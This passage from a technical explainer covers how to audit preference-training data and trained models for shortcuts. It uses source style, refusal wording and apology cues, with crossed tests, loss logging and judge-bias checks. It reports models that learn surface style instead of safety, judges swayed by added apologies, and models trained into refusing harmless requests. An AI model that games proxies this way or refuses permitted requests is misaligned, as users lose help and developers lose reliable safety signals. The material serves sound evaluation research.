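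However, the embedding result is hard to interpret because embeddings encode both style and substance. An accuracy of 90% could come from a source's writing habits or from a real difference in helpfulness. Comparing it with the surface-feature result helps a little. If surface features reach 60% and embeddings reach 90%, most of the difference lies in something other than formatting, but the audit does not show what it is.

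Low separability is also ambiguous, because chosen and rejected answers can look inseparable even when every label is right. This can happen with mathematics and coding questions. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) left these out of its analysis of preference datasets because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

### Telling a source cue from a refusal

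Safety data is harder to check with any of these classifiers because refusals and compliant answers differ so much in length and wording. When the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, a style classifier should be right almost every time, even if the developer has built the dataset well. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the dataset is flawed. The developer needs to test the classifier on pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply.

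Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer, plus 2,000 pairs in which both answers refuse. A style classifier trained on the 10,000 pairs is right on 97% of them in cross-validation. If it is also right on 96% of the double refusals, it cannot be relying on the difference between refusing and complying. The most likely explanation is a cue to where each answer came from. If it is right on only 52% of the double refusals, which is within sampling error of chance, it probably reached 97% on the original pairs by distinguishing refusals from compliant answers.

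Pairs in which both answers comply are worth testing in the same way.

| Accuracy when both refuse | Accuracy when both comply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | The sources are recognizable whatever they do |
| 96% | 52% | The sources have different stock refusals |
| 52% | 96% | The sources differ only in longer, compliant answers |
| 52% | 52% | The classifier relied on refusal against compliance |

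A result near 50% needs a second check, because the classifier may have relied so heavily on refusals that it never learned a weaker source cue, just as an easy cue delays learning of a slower one in DPO. Training a new classifier on only the double refusals, again with folds grouped by prompt, shows whether the cue can be learned.

A high result also needs a closer look, because the classifier may have detected a difference that the developer wants the model to learn. This could happen if a judge always preferred refusals that explain the danger or suggest a safe alternative. Reading a few dozen pairs should show whether this is the case.

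If a dataset contains too few double refusals to test, the developer can ask each source to refuse the same harmful prompts and train a classifier to identify which source wrote each refusal. This requires no preference labels, and in fixed-source data the source determines the label.

### Hiding the prompt

This audit comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers gave crowd workers premises and asked them to write the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict the relation from the hypothesis alone.

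The cause was the workers' writing habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she was not taking money for them. Another wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding that she was selling them to provide for her family. Such habits made negation a sign of contradiction and purpose clauses a sign of a neutral hypothesis. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a classifier that reads only the hypothesis.

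*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses written by language models and again found that classifiers could predict the relation without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models may share some habits. If these habits also appear in preference data, collecting answers from many models might not remove a cue that separates model-written answers from human ones.

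The developer trains one classifier on the prompt and both answers, and another on the answers alone. If they are equally accurate, the label may not depend on the prompt. This matters for safety because refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others. If every prompt is harmful and every chosen answer refuses, a model could reach near-zero loss by learning to refuse everything. If the developer adds an equal number of harmless requests where the helpful answer is preferred, always choosing the refusal is right only half the time.

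But equal accuracy with and without the prompt is weak evidence of a shortcut, because answers often reveal the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to their embeddings did not improve label prediction. They suspect that the answers already imply the important details, as when an answer opens by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. In safety data, an answer that explains how to build a weapon makes the request fairly obvious.

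A high score with the prompt hidden shows that a model could ignore the prompt, but it may not do so in practice. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this in natural language inference by editing the contexts of examples so that a classifier that couldn't see the context had to fail. Models that read the whole input still got most of these examples right, even though their training data contained the artifacts.

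A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined SNLI examples that researchers considered hard because hypothesis-only classifiers failed on them. A model given the hypothesis and one word of the premise solved 15% of them. Preference pairs could contain a similar cue, for instance if chosen answers tend to repeat a word from the prompt.

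### Scoring wanted against unwanted differences

Huang and Goyal proposed the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) to measure how much of the difference between two answers is useful. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two answers, used as a proxy for the wanted difference. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The constant $\epsilon = 1$ keeps the denominator above zero. A pair gets a high score when a small change in text brings a large gain in quality.

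In the datasets for Llama-2-7B, the average score for single-source pairs, in units of $10^{-5}$, was 4.54 when the responses came from the model itself, 2.87 when they came from Gemma and 1.59 when they came from Mistral. It was 1.13 when a reward model chose between Gemma and Mistral responses, and 0.43 when the Gemma response was always preferred. The trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval fell in the same order.

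Over a wider set of datasets, DCRM's correlation with improvement on three chat benchmarks was 0.59 for AlpacaEval, 0.49 for Arena-Hard, and 0.20 for MT-Bench. The difference in log-probability alone had a correlation of −0.55 with improvement on AlpacaEval, so combining it with a reward model and an edit distance added little predictive power.

The score can also help build a dataset. For each prompt, Huang and Goyal took five answers from Gemma and five from Mistral, then paired the Gemma answer and the Mistral answer that gave the highest DCRM. Compared with taking only one answer from each model, this raised the win rate from 14.1% to 16.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 20.0% to 24.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Picking the pair with the largest reward margin from the same answers gave win rates of 16.2% and 21.7%, so much of the gain for Llama-2-7B came from having more answers to choose from.

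Choosing the most similar answers without considering reward works badly. With Llama-2-7B's own answers, this gave a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full score.

DCRM has a weakness in safety data, which these experiments did not test. For example, a pair in which a refusal beats a compliant answer by a reward margin of 0.10, with an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100, scores about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A pair of refusals with a margin of only 0.02, an edit distance of 20 and a log-probability difference of 5 scores about $19 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly four times as high. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring pairs could therefore discard the pairs that teach safety by contrasting refusal with compliance, and keep near-identical refusals, which are the most prone to likelihood displacement by the CHES score. Comparing DCRM scores only among pairs with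 the same combination of behaviors would avoid this.

The formula also scores each pair separately, so it cannot detect when the same stylistic difference recurs throughout the dataset. An appendix to the paper contains a possible example. For Llama-3.2-1B, fixed-source pairs in which Gemma's response was always preferred to Llama-3-8B's had an average DCRM of 2.27, about twice the 1.17 for pairs in which a reward model chose between Gemma's and Mistral's responses. But training on the fixed-source pairs gave a win rate of 10.3%, compared with 20.0% for the others.

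The paper's main results list that 10.3% for the pairs in which Gemma's response is always preferred to Mistral's. The appendix lists 17.8% for those pairs, and the scores on the other two benchmarks match the appendix, so 17.8% is probably correct. If so, training on these pairs raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate slightly from its initial 14.2%, though less than training on the reward model's labels did.

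### Searching for unknown cues

Movva and colleagues designed their method to find differences between paired answers without a predefined list of what to look for. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each of these differences with about four of its 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's values.

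None of the steps so far use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to choose between the answers. The results depend strongly on how the answers were produced. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each prompt, the pairs differed more in content and values.

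The last step is a logistic regression that estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. Across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. In Community Alignment, people's explanations of their choices matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

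Movva and colleagues used the method to find a serious problem in data from LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often voted for the harmful alternative. The labels themselves rewarded unsafe behavior, so the refusal feature was not an incidental shortcut. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result, which raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

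In HH-RLHF, the method showed that complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Oprea and Bâra had found almost the same refusal rate, 72% to 73%, among chosen and rejected answers in that dataset and concluded that refusal hardly affected preference. Their rate seems too high for a dataset with so many ordinary conversations, so their test probably counted many other answers as refusals. Even a perfect test could miss the effect if its results were averaged over the whole dataset, because refusing is better only for some requests.

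A feature's effect on which answer wins still needs interpretation. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most annotators were politically center or left, and the examples suggest that they rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant, not because they opposed sustainability. A model trained on these pairs might still learn to avoid the topic even when someone asks about it.

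### What a clean audit cannot rule out

A cue confined to a small part of the data barely affects a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the pairs concern safety, as in the *Olmo 3* data, and a source cue predicts every label in that tenth but is uninformative elsewhere. A classifier that used only this cue would have to guess on the other pairs, so it would be right on only 55% of the dataset. The developer therefore has to run each audit on the safety pairs separately, and ideally on each type of harmful request.

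Linear classifiers on formatting counts or embeddings miss cues that depend on word order or on an unusual combination of features, which a language model can use. Fine-tuning a small language model to predict the label, or to identify the source within double refusals, is a stricter test, but it detects only the cues that the small model can learn from the available pairs.

Pairs without shortcuts can still make poor training data. Random labels would pass every test for a predictive cue, but the model would learn nothing about safety from them. Pairs of nearly identical refusals from the same source would also pass, although training on them can make a model refuse less often. The developer also needs to check that the labels favor the safer answer and that enough pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer.

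## How to tell during and after training whether a model learned the shortcut

An audit of the data shows which cues a model could use, but the developer has to measure the model itself during and after training to find out which ones it used.

### Comparing loss curves

When the loss drops from 0.693 to almost zero within a few dozen steps, something in the pairs is easy to learn. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut, because plain refusals chosen over plain compliance would give the same curve. Comparing the curve with one from a second run that uses the same prompts, beta and learning rate but removes the suspected cue helps show whether the cue explains the drop.

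Wang and colleagues compared training on two preference datasets with the same prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the trained model wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell to near zero in the first few steps and stayed there. When the trained model wrote both and a reward model picked the better one, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. The source cue could explain this difference, but so could other features of the first dataset. It probably had a wider gap in quality, and its labels came from a fixed rule instead of a noisy reward model. The 27% gap in reward accuracy that Curci and colleagues found between fixed-source and pooled data is ambiguous for the same reasons.

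Two more runs would help show whether the model learned the difference in behavior or the source cue. In the first, a single model rewrites both answers in every pair, which keeps the difference in behavior but removes much of the source cue. In the second, both answers are refusals, one from each source, so little besides the source cue distinguishes them.

| Original pairs | Both answers rewritten by one model | Two refusals, one from each source | Likely reason for the fast drop |
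|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Fast | The source cue |
| Fast | Fast | Slow | The difference in behavior |
| Fast | Fast | Fast | Either would be enough |

The outcome in the last row is likely because sources are easy to recognize and refusals look nothing like compliant answers. In that case, loss curves cannot show which cue the model used.

### Why held-out pairs miss the problem

Developers normally set aside some of the pairs and measure reward accuracy on them. This detects a model that has memorized its training pairs, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the held-out pairs contain the same cue. In the two-cue example, the model would rank every held-out pair correctly even with a safety weight of only 0.17.

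Collecting more pairs from the same distribution doesn't help either. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO for log-linear policies, a simple class of models much like the one in the two-cue example. It finds two ways such a model comes to rely on a shortcut. In the first, the feature is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. The second, called leakage, can happen even if the feature is equally common in both, as long as it correlates with the difference that matters, such as the difference in safety. For example, emoji might appear mostly in the rejected answer when the two answers are nearly equal in safety, and mostly in the chosen answer when they are far apart. Penalizing emoji then helps with the close pairs, so the model learns to do it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that both routes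 depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample leaves the reliance in place.

### What to log besides the loss

The training log should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in separate columns, because the margin combines them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the logarithm gives the rejected answer an outsized influence. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the margin by as much as raising the chosen answer's from 0.1 to 1, so the loss can approach zero mainly because rejected answers have become very unlikely. A fall in both columns is a sign of likelihood displacement. A model that has learned a source shortcut may still show the expected pattern, with chosen answers becoming more likely and rejected ones less likely, so the columns help rule out displacement but don't detect the shortcut.

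Developers should split reward accuracy by source pairing, as Yang and colleagues recommend for preference benchmarks, and by which source won, because an average can hide poor accuracy on one group. For example, if one source wins four pairs in five, and a model is right on 95% of those pairs but only 40% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 84%. Fixed-source data has only one pairing, so developers also need to add some held-out pairs in which one source wrote both a refusal and a compliant answer, since the model can't use the source to choose between them.

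The third thing to track is the ASR at several checkpoints, using the same requests and judge each time. Because most of the change in loss can happen very early, the checkpoints should be close together at the start, for instance after 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. If the loss drops sharply by step 30 while the ASR barely changes, better ranking is not producing safer answers. If the ASR falls and later rises again, the model learned something about safety and then lost it.

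It is easy to forget to measure ASR at step 0, but without that baseline, an ASR of 0.50 after training could mean that the model became safer, if it started at 0.80, or less safe, if it started at 0.30. The full results table of Wang and colleagues covers only models after DPO, so it shows which data gave the safer model but not whether DPO on the worst data made a model less safe than it had been after SFT.

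### The crossed test

In an ordinary fixed-source safety pair, the safe answer has the chosen source's style and the unsafe answer has the rejected source's. A model can therefore rank the pair correctly using either safety or style. The crossed test swaps the styles so that safety and style favor different answers.

1. Collect a few hundred harmful requests that do not appear in the training data.
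2. For each request, prepare a refusal and a compliant answer in each of the two styles, which makes four answers. The compliant answers need no working details. Agreeing to help and giving a vague outline is enough.
3. Check the styles with a source classifier, and have people check that each answer refuses or complies as intended.
4. Compute the implicit reward of all four answers from the trained model and the reference model.
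5. Count how often the safe answer has the higher reward in ordinary pairs, and how often in crossed pairs, where the safe answer has the rejected source's style and the unsafe answer the chosen source's.

The implicit reward suits this test because it is zero for every answer before training, so any later difference in reward between answers comes from training.

Two models could both have 99% reward accuracy on ordinary pairs but differ on crossed pairs, where style and safety conflict. A model with 12% accuracy on crossed pairs ranks the unsafe answer higher 88% of the time, so it follows style. A model with 85% accuracy on them mostly follows safety.

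A rough calculation separates the effects of safety and style. It assumes that safety adds $s$ to the safe answer's margin, that style adds $t$ in ordinary pairs and subtracts $t$ in crossed pairs, and that the margin also includes standard normal noise. The safe answer then wins with probability $\Phi(s+t)$ in ordinary pairs and $\Phi(s-t)$ in crossed pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Solving for $s$ and $t$ gives the middle rows of the table, and the last two rows follow from them.

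| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy on crossed pairs | 12% | 85% |
| Effect of safety, $s$ | 0.58 | 1.68 |
| Effect of style, $t$ | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| Same style: the safe answer wins | 72% | 95% |
| Two refusals: the chosen source's style wins | 96% | 74% |

The first model has therefore learned something about safety, and the second still relies partly on the style cue. The developer can measure the last two rows directly, since the same four answers supply those pairs. If the measured values are far from the calculated ones, the effects of style and safety do not simply add up in the model, and the calculation is too crude.

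*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses a stricter standard. Some of its questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several correct answers. Part of the score on these questions depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Applied to the crossed test, this standard would require the worse-scoring refusal to beat the better-scoring compliant answer by more than the two refusals differ from each other.

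The closest thing to a real crossed test is the set of pairs in Yang and colleagues' audit where people had preferred the usual loser. The fine-tuned 7B text judge scored 66.5 overall but only 20.4 on these pairs, where guessing would give about 50. Both scores are necessary because a model can also do well on these pairs by using the shortcut in reverse. Another of their models, trained to ignore length and source, scored 58.4 on these pairs but only 46.2 overall because it had learned to favor the usual loser.

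The crossed test measures how a model ranks texts, but a shortcut in the ranking may not affect what the model writes. To check, the developer can have the model answer new harmful requests, then run a source classifier on the answers and have a judge rate them for harm. If most answers now resemble GPT-4o's in style but half of them still comply, the model has picked up the style without the refusals.

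### When rewriting adds a cue of its own

The four answers seldom exist already. A safety-trained source will rarely write the compliant one, so the developer usually has to ask a language model to rewrite a text in that source's style. The rewriting model's own style also affects the wording. If it produces only the crossed pairs, their wording will differ from that of the ordinary pairs, and the implicit reward may rank them badly just because the wording is unfamiliar, as happened with the paraphrases that Razin and colleagues tested.

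The developer can fix this by passing all four answers through the same rewriting model, including the two that are supposed to keep their style. If accuracy on ordinary pairs then drops from 99% to 75%, rewriting alone accounts for that drop, and the developer should compare accuracy on the crossed pairs with 75% rather than 99%.

A "crossed" answer may also keep its old style after rewriting, since Sun and colleagues found that a paraphrase usually leaves the original author recognizable. The rewriting model can also change more than the style, for instance by adding a warning to the unsafe answer.

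*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often people and models prefer each version in pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon, with length kept roughly equal. For each feature, people judged 100 randomly chosen pairs. People should find two refusals about equally safe if they differ only in style. If they clearly find one safer, the rewriting changed more than the style.

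### Measuring style sensitivity during training

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) turned a related test into a training method. They trained separate reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on human preference data. For each chosen answer, they prepared variants that should mean the same but look different. Simple rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, replace flattering or formulaic phrases, or shorten an answer that is much longer than the rejected one. A variant for a chat or safety prompt must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. The thresholds for mathematics and code are higher, and all numbers must be preserved.

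During training, the current reward model scores the variants. Let $m_i$ be the reward margin of pair $i$, and $m_{i,k}$ the margin after variant $k$ has replaced the chosen answer. With $K_i$ variants, the sensitivity of the pair and its weight in the loss are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}\big|m_i - m_{i,k}\big| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\big[m_{i,k}<0\big], \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i)$$

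The first term is the average shift in the margin. The second is the share of variants that score below the rejected answer, multiplied by a penalty $\mu$. If a pair has a margin of 0.5 and its two variants have margins of 0.4 and −0.1, the first term is 0.35. Half the variants have negative margins, so with $\mu$ at 0.5 the second term is 0.25. The sensitivity is the sum, 0.60, so the pair gets 40% of its normal weight. The first 5% of training uses the normal loss. The scoring adds about 12% to the computation.

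| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

In RM-Bench's hard pairs, surface cues are a poor guide to quality, which makes them similar to crossed pairs. The plain 4B model scored below chance on them, so the cues were misleading it. DynaCF raised its accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. The method seems to have removed the model's reliance on surface cues without teaching it much about judging quality.

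When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once before training, the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score fell to 66.4, below the 69.0 of normal training. Computing them once after the warm-up gave 67.7, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. How much a pair encourages a shortcut therefore seems to depend on what the model has already learned, which an audit of the data cannot show. A run with the same weights shuffled among the pairs would have tested whether the gain comes from downweighting the right pairs.

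The formula's second term is meant to count preference flips, but it penalizes any variant with a negative margin, even if the model had already ranked the original pair wrongly and nothing flipped. A model that follows style ranks pairs wrongly when the label goes against style, so DynaCF gives less weight to pairs that could correct the model.

### What carries over to DPO

The analysis by Moya and colleagues concerns DPO itself, so there is good theoretical reason to expect the same kind of reliance there. The measurement is harder to transfer. In the margin shift, the rejected answer cancels, which for DPO leaves

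$$\big|m_i - m_{i,k}\big| = \beta\,\big|\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_{w,k})\big|$$

where $y_{w,k}$ is the variant and $\rho$ is again the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. A separate reward model gives one score to the whole text, but this quantity is a sum over tokens, so it changes with length. If each token of the chosen answer has gained 0.125 nats, as in the earlier example of a margin of 5, then cutting 100 tokens shifts the margin by 1.25 at $\beta = 0.1$. That is enough to push the pair down to the minimum weight, even if the model has no interest in length as such. Dividing by the number of tokens would reduce this problem.

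DPO also raises the probability of the exact words in the training answers, so any rewording of those answers lowers their implicit reward. A better test would measure the shift in reward on held-out answers and compare each style change with a neutral rewording of similar size.

The rules need care with safety data. A refusal is still a refusal without "I'm sorry", but deleting "I can't help with that" as a formulaic phrase may remove the refusal itself, in which case the reward should change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their variants sometimes alter useful content and that they tested only the chosen answers.

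### Judges that react to an apology

All of this assumes that the ASR measures safety well, which depends on the judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges on 2,303 pairs of answers. In one experiment, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The two are equally safe, so the judge should call a tie.

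GPT-4o usually judged the apologetic copy safer than the original. The share of comparisons in which it favored the copy exceeded the share in which it favored the original by 83 percentage points. For GPT-4 Turbo the difference was 97 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 13 points in that model's favor. The order of the answers had an even larger effect on some judges, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 29 points.

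The judges agreed with the human majority in 62% to 71% of cases, but those that agreed more often were not reliably harder to sway, so agreement with people did not reveal the problem. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than single judges but still reacted to apologies and order. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse.

GPT-4o also judged the answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but it scored them one at a time against written rules, so the 83 points do not apply directly. If it had the same bias, it would have favored models that had picked up its polite phrasing. Yet the models trained on GPT-4o's answers scored among the least safe, so this bias probably did not create the gap and may have made it look smaller.

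A developer can run a similar check in an afternoon by adding an apology to 50 answers that the judge has marked harmful and having the judge score them again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of asking which of two answers is safer.

### Useless answers and needless refusals

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also come from a model that has stopped giving useful answers. If the model changes the subject, repeats the request or produces nonsense, the judge will count the answer as safe. Sorting answers into refusals, harmful answers and everything else separates these failures from real refusals. A large third group suggests that training has damaged the model rather than made it safer.

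The cutoff affects how in-between answers are counted, and Wang and colleagues counted a 4 as safe. Their average scores limit how many answers can have scored 4. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own, the ASR was 0.52 and the average score was 3.64, so at most 18 more answers in 100 scored 4. With single-source pairs, the ASR was 0.03 and the average was 1.30, so at most 6 more in 100 did. If the 4s were counted as successful attacks, the two ASRs would still differ by at least 43 percentage points.

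Over-refusal is the opposite failure. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, and training on harmful prompts alone can teach a model to do this. The developer therefore also needs a test set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones has an average accuracy of 77.5% across the two sets. A model that refuses 88% and 3% averages 92.5%, so it is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones despite its higher ASR.

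Wang and colleagues tested general ability on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and models trained on the different datasets scored similarly. These benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they would not show whether the models with the lowest ASR had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Benchmarks for reward models can have the same weakness. The safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 prompts and is meant to test both correct refusal and correct compliance, but Malik and colleagues describe each item as one noncompliant answer and three compliant ones. If the noncompliant answer is always the right choice, a reward model that always favors refusals would get a perfect score. Some of DynaCF's gain on this part could then reflect a stronger general bias toward refusals.

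### Narrow sets of requests

A hundred blunt requests from one public collection test only one kind of situation. Such a test would have missed nearly all of the safety loss that Geng and colleagues measured after DPO, because that loss was a drop in resistance to jailbreaks.

Old public test sets may also inflate a model's score, because their prompts or close variants can end up in training data. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased requests from real users, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. RewardBench 2 is also harder by design, so familiarity with the old prompts explains at most part of that drop.

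Both the results and the judge's reliability can also vary by type of harm. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments, the best judge agreed with people on 78% of the pairs about child sexual abuse material, but no judge reached 60% on self-harm. An overall ASR mixes categories that the judge assesses reliably with ones that it doesn't. Reporting each category separately avoids this but requires many more requests, since 20 per category are too few to tell an ASR of 40% from one of 60%.

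## What changing the data or the loss shows about the cause

A remedy can help identify a cause if it changes only one thing. Most remedies for poor safety after training change several things, and many of those tested on harmful requests don't use preference pairs.

### Changing which source wins

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and varied which source the preferred answers came from. For each prompt, it collected four answers from this starting model and four from other open models. A single judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored each answer from 0 to 9.

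The comparison used three datasets, in which every pair contained one of the model's own answers and one outside answer. In the first dataset, either could be the chosen answer. In the second, the chosen answer was always a high-scoring one from the model and the rejected answer a low-scoring one from outside. In the third, the chosen answer was always a high-scoring one from outside and the rejected answer a low-scoring one from the model. The labels agreed with the judge's scores in all three, but in the last two the source also predicted every label.

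| Training pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own answer always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Own answer always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

Results were at least 6 points worse when the source predicted the label, as expected under the shortcut hypothesis. He and colleagues suggest that explanation but did not test it. Pairing high scorers with low scorers may also have widened the gaps in quality, which could be responsible instead. In a separate comparison, results were 5.4 points worse with pairs whose scores differed by 4 or more than with pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3.

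The shortcut hypothesis doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows. The source predicts the label equally well in both, yet the model did 7.5 points worse when its own answers were always the rejected ones, and ended up slightly below where it had started. *AIR* attributes this to DPO pushing down the probability of the model's own outputs. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-source pairs, the model's own answer is also always rejected, in favor of GPT-4o's, so both the shortcut and this effect may have contributed to their high attack success rates, though *AIR* includes no safety test.

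In the same experiments, mixing the model's own answers with outside answers helped. When score gaps were equal, pairs with one of each beat pairs of two own answers by 2.6 points and pairs of two outside answers by 1.4 points. This fits the gains that Curci and colleagues saw from pooled data. It also means that the safest arrangement in Wang and colleagues' experiments may not be the best for general ability.

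### Putting safe answers in the model's own words

Four methods published in 2026 train a model on safe answers that it wrote or reworded itself. The model learns to imitate good answers or match a teacher's token probabilities, and none of the methods uses DPO pairs. Without a chosen and a rejected answer, the model cannot use an answer's source to tell which one is preferred, so these experiments cannot test the shortcut hypothesis. But they can show whether unfamiliar wording is enough to stop a model from learning safety.

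Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed little besides the wording of the training data. They had s1.1-7B, the model they were training, rephrase the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets written by other models or by people. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task, they kept the original text. They then ran SFT on the original and rewritten versions with the same settings.

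| Safety dataset | Safe answers, original / rewritten | Harmful answers on BeaverTails, original / rewritten | Reasoning, original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.3% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% / 96.3% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 18.5% / 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% / 98.1% | 17.1% / 4.8% | 40.7% / 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% / 98.4% | 40.0% / 39.9% | 21.1% / 42.3% |

The first column of results averages three safety tests. The model learned to refuse about equally well from either version, but the outside wording reduced its reasoning ability much more. The main exception is STAR-1, where rewriting cut harmful answers on BeaverTails by almost three quarters.

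The model also learned to refuse quickly, with only ten of the original STAR-1 examples raising the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%. So if a similar model still complies after DPO on outside answers, unfamiliar wording alone probably isn't the reason. The comparison between the two answers, or the loss, probably matters more.

Some of this safety came from also refusing harmless requests, though. After training on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 data, the model answered only about half of XSTest's harmless requests, which sound dangerous. With ten STAR-1 examples, it answered 30%.

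Xie and colleagues also report a version of the experiment that uses less compute by updating only a small set of added parameters. The model trained on data rewritten in its own words gave 98.7% safe answers, and the model trained on the original data gave 38.3%. However, the second model's scores match the untrained model's to the decimal on all three safety tests. Its training probably had no effect, so the gap may not show an advantage from using the model's own words.

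### When the model writes the answers itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained a model only on its own answers. Before each harmful request, they added an instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discarded any unsafe answers. The model then trained on the remaining answers with the instruction removed, together with its ordinary answers to harmless requests.

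The experiments covered seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The safety score averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 19.6 to 4.5, compared with 15.4 after training on STAR-1 and 29.4 after training on SafeChain, a dataset of answers from a larger DeepSeek model. Reasoning scores were almost the same after all three.

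ThinkSafe also took its prompts from SafeChain, so SafeChain is the closer comparison. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, and the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, one of the three tests, rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Imitating outside answers can therefore damage safety even without rejected answers or labels. Since the same model became safer after training on STAR-1, the content of the answers may matter more than whether another model wrote them.

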